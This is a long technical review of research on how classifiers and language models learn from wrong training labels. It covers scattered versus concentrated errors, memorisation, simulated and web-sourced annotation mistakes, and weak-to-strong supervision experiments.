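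The calculation depends on the wrong labels being scattered. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. Almost all of a new poodle's neighbours are then other poodles labelled "cat", so counting more neighbours doesn't help. To reproduce this on MNIST, the researchers used a network trained on clean labels to group the images of each digit into clusters of similar-looking ones. For each digit, they gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell to about 80% when the errors were concentrated in this way, but stayed near 100% when they were scattered at random. The concentrated errors had created a reversal region covering a fifth of the digits, and the network got roughly that fifth wrong.

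Drory and colleagues call the neighbour vote a first-order approximation for networks. A network has no fixed number of neighbours, so they compared its measured accuracy with the curves predicted for several values of K. The predictions followed the measurements closely in most settings. They expected longer training to make the networks memorise wrong labels, so they stopped training early, using held-out data to decide when.

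### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

That concern came from earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who found that standard networks can fit an entire training set whose labels are assigned at random. Such labels contain no pattern, so a network can reproduce them only by memorising each one. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks nevertheless tend to learn the simple patterns in correctly labelled data first and fit the contradictory labels later. Liu and colleagues built on this "early learning" in 2020. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts this history and notes that many methods for noisy data now rely on early learning, by treating the examples a network fits easily as most likely to be labelled correctly.

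Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked memorisation in a small network trained on MNIST. After each pass through the training data, they counted how many mislabelled images the network assigned to the true digit and how many to the wrong recorded one. As the network reproduced more of the wrong labels, its answers on the training images depended more on which wrong labels those images had received. On new images with freshly drawn wrong labels, that dependence stayed near zero, as expected for labels that contain no pattern.

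A formula in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why networks eventually memorise wrong labels. The gradient for each example contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network currently gives to the recorded label. Once the network gives a 99% probability that a photograph shows a dog, this factor is 0.01 if the label is "dog" and at least 0.99 if it is "cat". The correct labels then contribute very little, so what remains of the average gradient comes mainly from the wrong ones. The gradients from the wrong labels still conflict with each other on the features that all dogs share. But every photograph also has details of its own, such as its background, and a large network can use those to change its answer for one photograph while barely affecting the rest.

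Pretraining does not prevent this. Li and colleagues took image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels. The table shows their results for a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks used in the early experiments. The wrong labels in the 39% row are human annotators' mistakes, and those in the other two noisy rows are random flips.

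| Wrong labels | Training labels the network disagrees with after 2 epochs | After 40 epochs | Test error after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 20% (random) | 22.0% | 0.2% | 9.4% |
| 39% (human) | 39.5% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| 58% (random) | 61.0% | 1.9% | 51.9% |

After two epochs, the network rejected about as many labels as were wrong. After forty, it reproduced nearly all of them and made many more mistakes on new photographs. Having more classes did not prevent this, as the same type of network eventually fitted every wrong label on photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels wrong. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) found a similar pattern in an older convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on clean test images rose at first, but its final accuracy was lower when more labels were wrong.

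Networks usually fit right labels before wrong ones, but the order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some of the training answers replaced at random. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. The same happened with a small network on MNIST. In both cases every step used the whole training set, and Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels can then have larger gradients than right ones from the start. This need not conflict with Rolnick and colleagues' finding that larger batches help, because they measured how well a network classifies new images after training, not which training labels it fits first.

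### What memorising does to new inputs

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) showed in *Distributional Generalization* that memorising wrong labels usually causes errors on new examples too. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs as either "animal" or "object" and then changed 30% of the cats to "object". Cats are a tenth of the data, so only 3% of all the labels were wrong. After training until it reproduced every training label, the network classified about 30% of new cat photographs as objects, although no label had told it which animals were cats. Its classification of other animals was largely unaffected.

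An averaging model would have classified all the cats as animals, because 70% of them had that label. The memorising network behaved more like the single-neighbour row in the table of votes. The nearest training example to a new cat is probably another cat, which is labelled "object" 30% of the time. In another test, the researchers relabelled images of one CIFAR-10 class as a second class, with a probability that they raised from 0 to 1. An ideal learner would switch from no errors to all errors at 50%, but the network's share of errors rose roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels.

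Nakkiran and Bansal generalise this in a conjecture they call feature calibration. A feature here is any way of sorting inputs into groups, such as "cat" and "not cat". It is distinguishable if the same kind of model, trained on the same number of examples labelled with that feature, would learn to recognise it. The conjecture says that for a memorising model f and every distinguishable feature L,

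(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y)

The conjecture is that, within each group of new inputs, the model gives each answer about as often as that label occurs in the group, though not necessarily for the right individuals. For instance, 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet are terriers, and an early network called AlexNet classified 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though it was often wrong about which ones. The researchers proved the conjecture for single-nearest-neighbour classifiers under a mild condition, and found similar behaviour in decision trees and kernel methods.

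A fifth of the tigers are labelled "cheetah", so under the conjecture a memorising network will label about a fifth of new tigers "cheetah", even though "tiger" is the most likely label for each one. The Pomeranians are all labelled "cat", so memorising and averaging give the same wrong answer. How the model is trained therefore affects the damage from scattered errors but not from concentrated ones.

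The conjecture has limits, some of which Nakkiran and Bansal report themselves. A simpler, fully connected network could not tell cats from dogs well enough to confine the errors to cats. Networks stopped early do not follow the conjecture, and neither do votes of several neighbours or of several models. The researchers also leave open exactly which data and models it covers, and say only that it should hold for "natural" ones. (A companion conjecture concerns how often two memorising models agree with each other.)

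Li and colleagues' pretrained transformer only partly fits the conjecture. If it had copied one neighbour's label each time, its test error would have been close to the share of wrong labels. With 58% random flips, the error was 52%, close to what copying predicts. With 20%, it was 9%, less than half of what copying predicts, though the network had memorised nearly every wrong label in both cases. Human labelling errors fell in between, with a test error of 28% for 39% wrong labels. Memorising a label evidently changes the answers for some nearby inputs but not all.

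In some tasks, memorising wrong labels changes almost none of a model's answers to new problems. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Around step 4,000, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems. It then memorised the wrong answers, yet stayed nearly perfect on new problems, where feature calibration would predict an error rate of about 5%. Du and colleagues could often read the correct sum from the model's middle layers, even for problems whose wrong answers it had memorised. The model still did the correct calculation, and a small adjustment to it, mainly in the last layer, produced the wrong answer.

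Liu and Lu's networks also retained the rule alongside the memorised answers. Each unit's weights formed a wave pattern, and when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency of each wave, the network got nearly all new problems right, even when 80% of the training answers had been wrong. Arithmetic suits this technique because an exact rule covers every case. Nobody has an equivalent formula for telling dogs from cats, and Liu and Lu's more general method for separating the rule from the memorised answers recovered much less.

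Results for larger language models are mixed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning three pretrained models to tell positive from negative reviews, with some of the labels flipped.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
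| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, all three models averaged out most of the errors. With 40% flipped, a model that averages out errors should still do well, because 60% of the labels are right, but Qwen2 fell to 58% accuracy, about what copying individual labels would give. The figures are too erratic for fine comparisons. For example, Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and on a separate question-answering task it scored 52 with 30% wrong answers and 74 with 40%. All three models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

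### When averaging wins

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the network memorises the wrong labels. *LiNC* (2026) gives an example with a vision transformer trained on DermaMNIST, a set of images of skin conditions. With half of the labels flipped at random, test accuracy rose to 75.3% and then fell to 56.5% as training continued. Across ten medical datasets at the same noise level, accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points between the best epoch and the last.

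Engineers need some held-out examples to find the best moment to stop training. If there are enough of them, their labels can also contain random flips, since such flips preserve the ranking of the network's versions. Rules that need no held-out labels are less dependable. Baygorrea and Gomes tried stopping when the network's outputs were most complex by one measure. This worked about as well as established rules when up to 40% of labels were wrong, but much worse from 60% upwards.

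Early stopping also has a drawback, because networks learn some correct labels late. After two epochs of training on clean CIFAR-100 labels, the predictions of Li and colleagues' transformer still differed from 8.8% of those labels, but after forty epochs they differed from practically none. Rare or unusual examples are likely to be affected most, because few similar examples share their labels.

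Regularisation, or penalising complicated solutions during training, can have a similar effect without cutting training short. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a kernel method on MNIST with noisy labels and varied the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model reproduced the label errors on the training digits and, at about the same rates, on new ones. A stronger penalty reduced these errors on both sets of digits and brought the model closer to the ideal classifier. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a vision transformer was trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. A penalty designed to discourage memorising made it fit fewer of the wrong labels while still fitting most of the right ones, and test accuracy was highest at a strong setting. Weight decay, an ordinary penalty that keeps the weights small, does not always prevent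 memorising. Liu and Lu found that strengthening it only raised the network size needed to memorise all the wrong answers.

Restricting which weights can change may also help. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which methods that train only a small set of added weights were generally more robust to wrong labels than training the whole model. The paper's own results show that this isn't enough by itself, since Qwen2 was trained this way and lost more accuracy at 40% flips than GPT-2, which had all its weights trained.

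More data helps an averaging model because each prediction can draw on more nearby labels. With 40% of labels flipped, taking a majority vote of 101 neighbours instead of 15 reduces the errors from 21% to about 2%. More data helps a memorising model much less, because each prediction still in effect copies one neighbour's label, only from a closer neighbour. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore don't expect memorising models to approach the ideal classifier even with unlimited data, if the models grow with the data and keep fitting every label.

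A vote among several networks can average out random flips even when each network has memorised them. Nakkiran and Bansal found preliminary evidence that if they retrained a network many times on fresh data in which 20% of dogs were labelled "cat", it would classify any given test dog as a cat in about 20% of the runs. A majority vote among these networks would then nearly always give "dog". Even if each network had a 30% chance of misclassifying an input, independently of the others, a vote of 15 would be wrong only 5% of the time. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a related benefit in language models trained repeatedly on the same text. A single model's predictions of new text were best after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then got worse, but averaging the outputs of several models reduced the decline. That experiment had no deliberately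 wrong labels, so it shows only that averaging models counteracts overfitting in general.

All of these methods rely on the right label being the most common one among similar examples. Concentrated errors in 20% of the labels brought accuracy down to 80% even though Drory and colleagues stopped training their networks early. In the mislabelled clusters, the wrong label was the consistent pattern that a network learns first.

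## How image and data classifiers learn systematic label errors

A cluster of similar images that all carry the same wrong label is an extreme case. More often, annotators mislabel inputs that resemble another class, such as a shirt that looks like a coat, and label most of the others correctly. Several research groups have simulated such mistakes and compared their effects with those of random label flips at the same error rate. The systematic errors usually reduced accuracy more than random flips in tasks with two classes, but often reduced it less in tasks with a hundred or more. A drop in accuracy does not prove that a network has learned the annotators' mistake, so researchers have to test for that separately.

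### Mislabelling the lookalikes

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* describes a method for finding the images that an annotator would most plausibly confuse. A first network learns from correct labels and gives every image a score zᵢ for each class i. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. For scores of 6, 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.2%, while a temperature of 3 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The higher temperature makes it clearer which other class an image resembles. The researchers then train a second network on a mixture of the correct labels and these softened probabilities. They pick the images that the second network rates as most similar to another class and give them that class's label. Most of these images lie close to the boundary between two classes.

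They tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and tested a small convolutional network against correct labels.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy with random flips | With class-conditional noise | With mislabelled lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 15% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 76% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 57% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 43% |

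With 35% of the labels wrong, the lookalikes lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points more than random flips did. The class-conditional noise, which followed a trained network's typical confusions, was almost harmless at that rate but the worst of the three at 75%. So the ranking depends on the amount of noise and on the dataset, since on CIFAR-100 the most harmful errors were clustered ones like those Drory and colleagues used.

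Training on more data improved accuracy when the label errors were random flips, but not when they were mislabelled lookalikes. At the 35% error rate, going from a tenth of the training images to all of them raised accuracy from 82% to 89% with random flips, while accuracy with mislabelled lookalikes went from 77% to 76%. The theory of the reversal region predicts this.

### Telling a learned error from lost accuracy

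A network that loses 13 points may be giving scattered wrong answers, or it may have learned to give the annotators' wrong answer. To tell which, researchers need new inputs of the affected kind for which they know both the correct label and the label the faulty process would record. They can then count how often the network gives that wrong label.

Benjelloun, Lamiroy and Koudou (2022) call this count noisy fitting:

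noisy fitting = (mislabelled test images that the network gives their wrong label) / (all mislabelled test images)

A companion measure, clean fitting, is the share of correctly labelled test images that the network gets right. The label errors came from an artificial annotator whose training was stopped when its error rate on the test images reached 10% or 20%. Networks trained on the annotator's answers had the following scores.

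| Dataset | Clean fitting | Noisy fitting |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of digits) | about 97% | 40–50% |
| CIFAR-10 | over 80% | about 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | over 60% | 15–25% |
| PASCAL VOC (photographs of 20 kinds of object) | about 50% | 10–30% |

With random flips and class-conditional noise, noisy fitting stayed very low. That is to be expected even of a network that memorises. It may call a fifth of new tigers cheetahs, but it can't know which ones the annotators would have got wrong, so it would match only about a fifth of the wrong labels in the test set. If the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, it would match about 2%. Scores of 35% to 50% at error rates of 10% and 20% require some ability to recognise the affected images. (Benjelloun and colleagues wanted errors that networks could learn and dropped the kinds that scored low, so their figures are not typical of label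 noise in general.)

Noisy fitting can overstate how much error a network learns from its labels, because a network trained on perfect labels also makes mistakes on hard images, and some of these would coincide with the annotator's. A fair test needs such a network as a control. On SVHN, the unpruned network trained on correct labels was wrong on only 3.6% of test images. Even if all of those mistakes had matched the annotator's, noisy fitting would have been at most 36% at the 10% error rate and 18% at the 20% rate. The measured 40–50% is higher, so the networks must have learned part of the error from the labels. The same calculation is inconclusive for CIFAR-10, because the clean network was wrong on 6.4% of images. The error rate on CIFAR-10 did double, to 13.1%, when 10% of the labels were wrong.

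The Fashion-MNIST experiment allows a similar check, because the researchers also tested the network on held-out images with the same kind of label errors. When 35% of those labels are wrong, a perfect classifier agrees with only 65% of them. The network trained on mislabelled lookalikes agreed with 83%, so it must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 18% of the images, or about half of those with wrong labels. The network's ordinary mistakes can't explain all of this, since it made only 9% errors when trained on labels with few random flips. The same calculation shows that it reproduced at least half of the wrong labels at every error rate in the table from 15% upwards. With 35% random flips, the network agreed with 58% of the held-out labels, as a mostly accurate classifier would.

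### Errors near the boundary and far from it

In Oyen and colleagues' theory, errors on lookalikes, which lie near the boundary between classes, should do less harm than errors on the clearest inputs. They tested this on up to ten overlapping clusters of points, with 100 training points per class, and varied which points were mislabeled but not how many. In one version, the points to mislabel were selected at random, and only the choice of wrong label depended on a point's position. The network then did about as well as with class-conditional noise. Accuracy depended more on which points were mislabeled, and it fell most when those points were far from the true boundaries. The Fashion-MNIST result is compatible with this because it compared errors on lookalikes with random flips, not with errors on clear images.

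The effect was smaller on real photographs. The researchers computed a feature vector for each CIFAR image and counted an image as clear if its vector was much closer to its own class's average than to any other class's. They then mislabelled mostly clear images, giving each the label of the nearest other class, and compared the result with class-conditional noise.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Accuracy with class-conditional noise | With errors on clear images |
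|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 58.9% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 42.2% | 37.2% |

One likely reason is that the fingerprints mainly capture shapes. An image whose fingerprint is typical of its class may not be typical in the features a network learns, so the errors may have been more scattered than intended.

### Simulated and human annotators

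In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), Gu, Masotto and colleagues used networks as stand-ins for annotators. They trained 10 to 20 networks of different designs on about half of a dataset, with correct labels, and had them label the other half. They varied the annotators' accuracy by changing training time and other settings. For each image, they kept the label from one randomly chosen annotator, then trained a new network on these labels. They trained another network on the same images with labels flipped at random at the same error rate.

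| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | Accuracy with random flips | With simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats vs Dogs | 2 | 20% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| PatchCamelyon | 2 | 23% | 81.6% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48% | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 25% | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 43% | 29.9% | 46.7% |

PatchCamelyon consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue, some of which contain tumours. With correct labels, the same type of network was 97.8% accurate on cats and dogs, so the simulated annotators' errors lowered its accuracy by about 12 points and the random flips lowered it by 9.

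Gu and colleagues explain the pattern by where the errors fall. With two classes, annotators' mistakes collect around the only boundary, so the network learns that boundary from bad labels. With a hundred classes, an annotator may mistake one mammal for another but will rarely call it a vehicle. These mistakes distort the boundaries between similar classes and leave the rest intact, whereas random flips also label vehicles as mammals.

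Label errors may also do more harm when the task is easier. Gu and colleagues built three tasks with twenty classes each from CIFAR-100, on which networks reached 80%, 65% and 55% accuracy when trained on correct labels. Errors by simulated annotators lowered accuracy most on the easiest task. On a hard task, the network would probably have got many of the mislabelled images wrong anyway. In the two-class tasks, the errors also did more harm when one class was much rarer than the other.

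Gu and colleagues compared these simulated annotators with people using CIFAR10-H, which has around 50 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Only about 4.8% of those labels are wrong, so they artificially raised the share of wrong ones. For each photograph, they then added up the absolute differences between the human and simulated label frequencies and halved the sum, which gives 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for no overlap. At the lowest error rate, the simulated annotators were only slightly closer to people than the simpler kinds of noise were, averaging 0.180, compared with 0.196 for class-conditional noise and 0.207 for random flips.

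Real human labelling errors on CIFAR-10 seem to have been about as harmful as random flips. Li and colleagues' transformer misclassified 28% of new photographs after memorising human labels. Interpolating between their results for random flips gives about 26% to 31% at the same rate of label errors, depending on the curve. This fits the small reversal region that Zhu and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10N. But CIFAR-10 has ten very different classes, and people might share more mistakes when classes are harder to tell apart.

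Islam and colleagues built a benchmark in which they damage inputs before a pool of classifiers labels them. In one version, they keep only inputs that every classifier labelled correctly before the damage, so they can trace later errors to it. The benchmark's 90 settings cover CIFAR-10, MNIST and Adult, a table of personal records. In Adult, they delete values or corrupt them, for instance by mixing up units. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels failed on some of these datasets in ways that they did not on datasets where fallible annotators made errors at comparable rates. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a noisy dataset will be.

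### Wrong images from web searches

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) present the main evidence against treating natural errors as the worse kind. They collected about 213,000 pictures through Google image search and asked three to five workers whether each one matched its label. They then replaced some of the correct pictures in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), with search results that the workers had rejected, leaving the labels unchanged. For comparison, they also made datasets with randomly flipped labels on the original pictures.

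The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled images when 60% of the training examples were mislabelled. The first number in each pair is the best accuracy during training, and the second is the accuracy at the end.

| Dataset | Network at the start | Random flips | Web errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | untrained | 44.6% / 26.0% | 57.6% / 49.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet | pretrained on ImageNet | 80.5% / 40.9% | 78.6% / 70.3% |
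| Stanford Cars | untrained | 9.1% / 6.8% | 66.2% / 66.2% |
| Stanford Cars | pretrained on ImageNet | 47.5% / 32.8% | 73.2% / 71.4% |

Without added errors, the best accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was 71–73% for networks trained from scratch and about 85% for pretrained networks. On the cars, it was about 91% for both. Web errors did less harm than random errors in most comparisons, and far less on the cars. The exception was the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet, whose best accuracy was slightly lower with web errors.

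Photographs from the web may differ in style from the originals, which would help a network ignore them. Jiang and colleagues therefore built another version entirely from web pictures, some labeled correctly and some incorrectly. Across ten error rates from 0 to 80%, the pretrained network's final accuracy on Mini-ImageNet had a standard deviation of about 5 points with web errors in either version, and 21 points with random flips.

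The small training set partly explains the result for the cars. It has about 42 photographs per car model, and when 60% of the labels are wrong, only about 17 of those are labeled correctly. The 25 or so mislabeled ones come from many other models. These errors create no reversal region, but a network trained from scratch needs far more examples to average them out.

Web label errors also leave the network with more useful examples than random errors do. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks tolerate web errors because the mislabelled pictures look like correctly labelled ones or are related to them in meaning. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) gives the example of the Honda Civic and Honda Accord, which people confuse more often from the side than from the front. A Civic labelled "Accord" still teaches a network something about what an Accord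 looks like, unlike a randomly chosen pick-up truck with the same label.

The third reason is that many web errors cannot show up in the test. Some of the wrong pictures for "ladybug" are flies and other insects that belong to none of the hundred classes. A network that learns to label every fly a ladybug loses no accuracy on a test without flies, because the reversal region lies outside the test set, but it might do badly on garden photos that include flies. To find out whether it had learned the error, researchers would have to test it on flies and compare its answers with those of a network trained on correct labels. They would need this control because any network without a class for flies has to assign them to some other class, and may well choose "ladybug" even if its training labels were correct.

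### How completely networks absorb the errors

Networks learn a systematic error almost completely when they can recognise the affected inputs and those inputs nearly always carry the same wrong label, as in Drory and colleagues' clusters. An imperfect annotator's errors are harder to predict, and the networks reproduced about a third to a half of them on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They reproduced a smaller share on the two datasets where they had also learned the correct labels less well. These figures include some mistakes the networks would have made anyway.

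Benjelloun and colleagues found that pruning their networks, which removed 95% to 99% of the connections and weights, generally increased noisy fitting. They had expected smaller networks to copy fewer label errors because such networks have less capacity for exceptions. Pruned networks also tend to be less accurate, so some of the extra matches with the wrong labels may be ordinary mistakes on hard images. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the convolutional network with a simpler, fully connected one changed the results little. These networks are all small by current standards, and none of the experiments varies size alone over a wide range.

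Pretraining reduces the loss of accuracy when the earlier data resemble the new task. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet lost accuracy more slowly on cats and dogs and on CIFAR-10 as the simulated annotators got worse. Pretraining did not help on the tissue images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned seven network designs on data containing their web errors and found that the better a design did on ImageNet, the better it did on the new task, with correlations of 0.91 for Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 for the cars. Networks that started untrained showed no such relationship. The Mini-ImageNet results overstate the benefit of pretraining, though, because its classes come from ImageNet and the network had already learned them from mostly correct labels. All of these experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a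 pretrained network copies a smaller share of the annotators' specific mistakes.

Longer training reduces accuracy mostly when the label errors are random flips. On Mini-ImageNet with 60% wrong labels, the pretrained network's accuracy fell 40 points from its peak to the end of training with random flips, but only 8 with web errors. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the errors come from the web, so stopping early may help little. The drop may also be small because memorising a fly as a ladybug doesn't lower accuracy on a test without flies.

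Mislabelled lookalikes give an engineer even less reason to suspect a problem. The Fashion-MNIST network learned from them about as fast as from correct labels. With 15% of the labels wrong, it scored 95% on held-out labels with the same kind of errors, but 84% on correct labels.

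## Language models trained on flawed labels and grades

Unlike an untrained image classifier, a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text before it starts a labelling task, so it may be able to answer a question correctly even when the training label is wrong. This earlier training could reduce the effect of wrong labels, but it could also help the model identify which questions the labeller tends to get wrong and learn those mistakes more exactly.

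### A weak teacher and a stronger student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much a large language model picks up from a small one's mistakes. They trained the small model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with correct labels and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on the correct labels. The result is the performance gap recovered:

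PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5. If it copied the teacher perfectly, its PGR would be 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. On 22 text-classification datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Students recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The students also agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if they copied some of its mistakes. *Trust Functions* notes that later studies still find a gap between such students and models trained on correct labels.

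### Equal accuracy, different errors

In the main experiment, the wrong labels are a small model's mistakes. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the number of errors the same and changed their pattern. They used SciQ, a set of science questions, each paired with a right or wrong answer. They ran each example through a mid-sized language model and recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers, or features. They then trained linear probes on these features. Linear probes are simple classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

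The teacher probe used only the first part of the feature list, and the student probe used all of it. The student could reproduce the teacher exactly by giving the extra features zero weight. Both probes used the same language model, so the student was "stronger" only in having more features. The teachers were trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the students.

When trained on the teacher's own labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher far more often than the teacher was right. The theory of the ideal learner predicts this result, because the teacher is a fixed rule and so every input it gets wrong is in the reversal region. When the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random label flips, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

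They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student trained on them was about as accurate as the teacher's original labels. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, although nothing in the data distinguished the two.

In a second test, on several other text datasets, Burns and colleagues started from correct labels and flipped as many as a small model would have got wrong. They flipped random examples in one version, the longest prompts in another, and the shortest in a third. In two more versions, they flipped the examples where a well-trained large model's predictions were least confident, or those where its predictions were correct and most confident. All the label sets were equally accurate, but the results varied widely. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students began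 to copy the errors much sooner than when the errors came from a small model. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the last test, the researchers made the teacher's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the teacher's verdict. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. They then added a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. This had raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but with the verdict in the prompt the PGR reached only 0.046. This is an extreme case, since a classifier in use doesn't normally see what the labeller would have said.

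### Why larger students copied fewer mistakes

In the main experiment, larger students agreed with the teacher's wrong answers less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to imitate the teacher.

This fits the results for the probes if copying depends on how easily a student can predict the errors compared with finding the right answers. A small language model's mistakes may be almost unpredictable for a much larger one, which can already produce most of the right answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have trouble fitting such mistakes, at least with limited training data. For the probes, the mistakes were easy to reproduce, and the student had no separate source of right answers.

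More training weakens the advantage of a large student. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. It must therefore have been learning the pattern of the teacher's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels. On the text datasets, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that point requires correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) derive a similar rise and fall mathematically in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, for a small two-layer network taught by a simpler one. With plentiful data, the student first corrects the teacher's labels, but further training can make it worse again.

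A theoretical bound from 2024, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) quotes, makes the cost of copying explicit:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a correction term. A student that copies every label has no misfit, so the bound doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the teacher. Disagreeing with the teacher isn't enough, since the student can also disagree by making new errors. Earlier proofs often handled this by assuming that the student's family of models contains the correct rule, and the 2025 paper removes that assumption.

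Scherlis and colleagues repeated the main experiment with openly available models in 2024, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) did the same with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks. It examines whether the improvement comes from differences in what the two models have learned. If they have learned different things, a student that starts at 60% accuracy might reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time.

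Human labellers may be a harder case. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have a good internal picture of how people behave, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small language model's.

### Wrong labels in machine-written training data

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two error patterns on a more practical task. They trained Laya, a model with about 395 million weights that reads a message and picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A larger language model wrote all 2,818 training messages, their labels, and the 1,065 test items.

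The researchers replaced some training labels with wrong ones. In one version, they picked the wrong label at random. In the other, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong one, the one that models trained on the original labels were most likely to predict in its place. For example, they relabeled some questions about logging in as password questions.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy with random flips | With confusable partners |
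|---|---|---|
| none added | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 10% | 86.7% | not run |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.4% |
| 40% | 78.1% | not run |

With 20% of labels wrong, confusable labels lowered accuracy more than twice as much as random flips did. At this rate, such class-conditional noise would lower an ideal learner's accuracy only on ambiguous messages. But Laya had limited data, and the confusable labels gave it a weaker signal. For a clear message in the twelve-option task, the relative signal strength is 0.78 with random flips and 0.60 with confusable labels.

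Khan and Misri then estimated the loss at a more realistic error rate. A language model from a different family relabelled the test items, and its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. At that rate, they put the loss at 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if the wrong labels are confusable partners of the right ones.

Both figures are linear interpolations between the model with no added errors and a single noisy run for each type of error. The run had 10% wrong labels for random flips and 20% for confusable partners. This difference exaggerates the contrast, because the loss from random flips was almost zero at 10% but 3.4 points at 20%. Interpolating from the 20% run would give a loss of 0.6 points for 3.5% random errors. The fair comparison is at 20% for both types, where the ratio is about 2 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. The 10% result is also uncertain, with a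 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

The design has other weak points. Khan and Misri chose the partners using the test items, which could make the confusable labels look more harmful than they are. They also didn't try a fixed partner that is easy to tell apart, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concentrating the errors from the effect of resemblance. (For handwritten digits, Rolnick and colleagues found that resemblance made little difference.)

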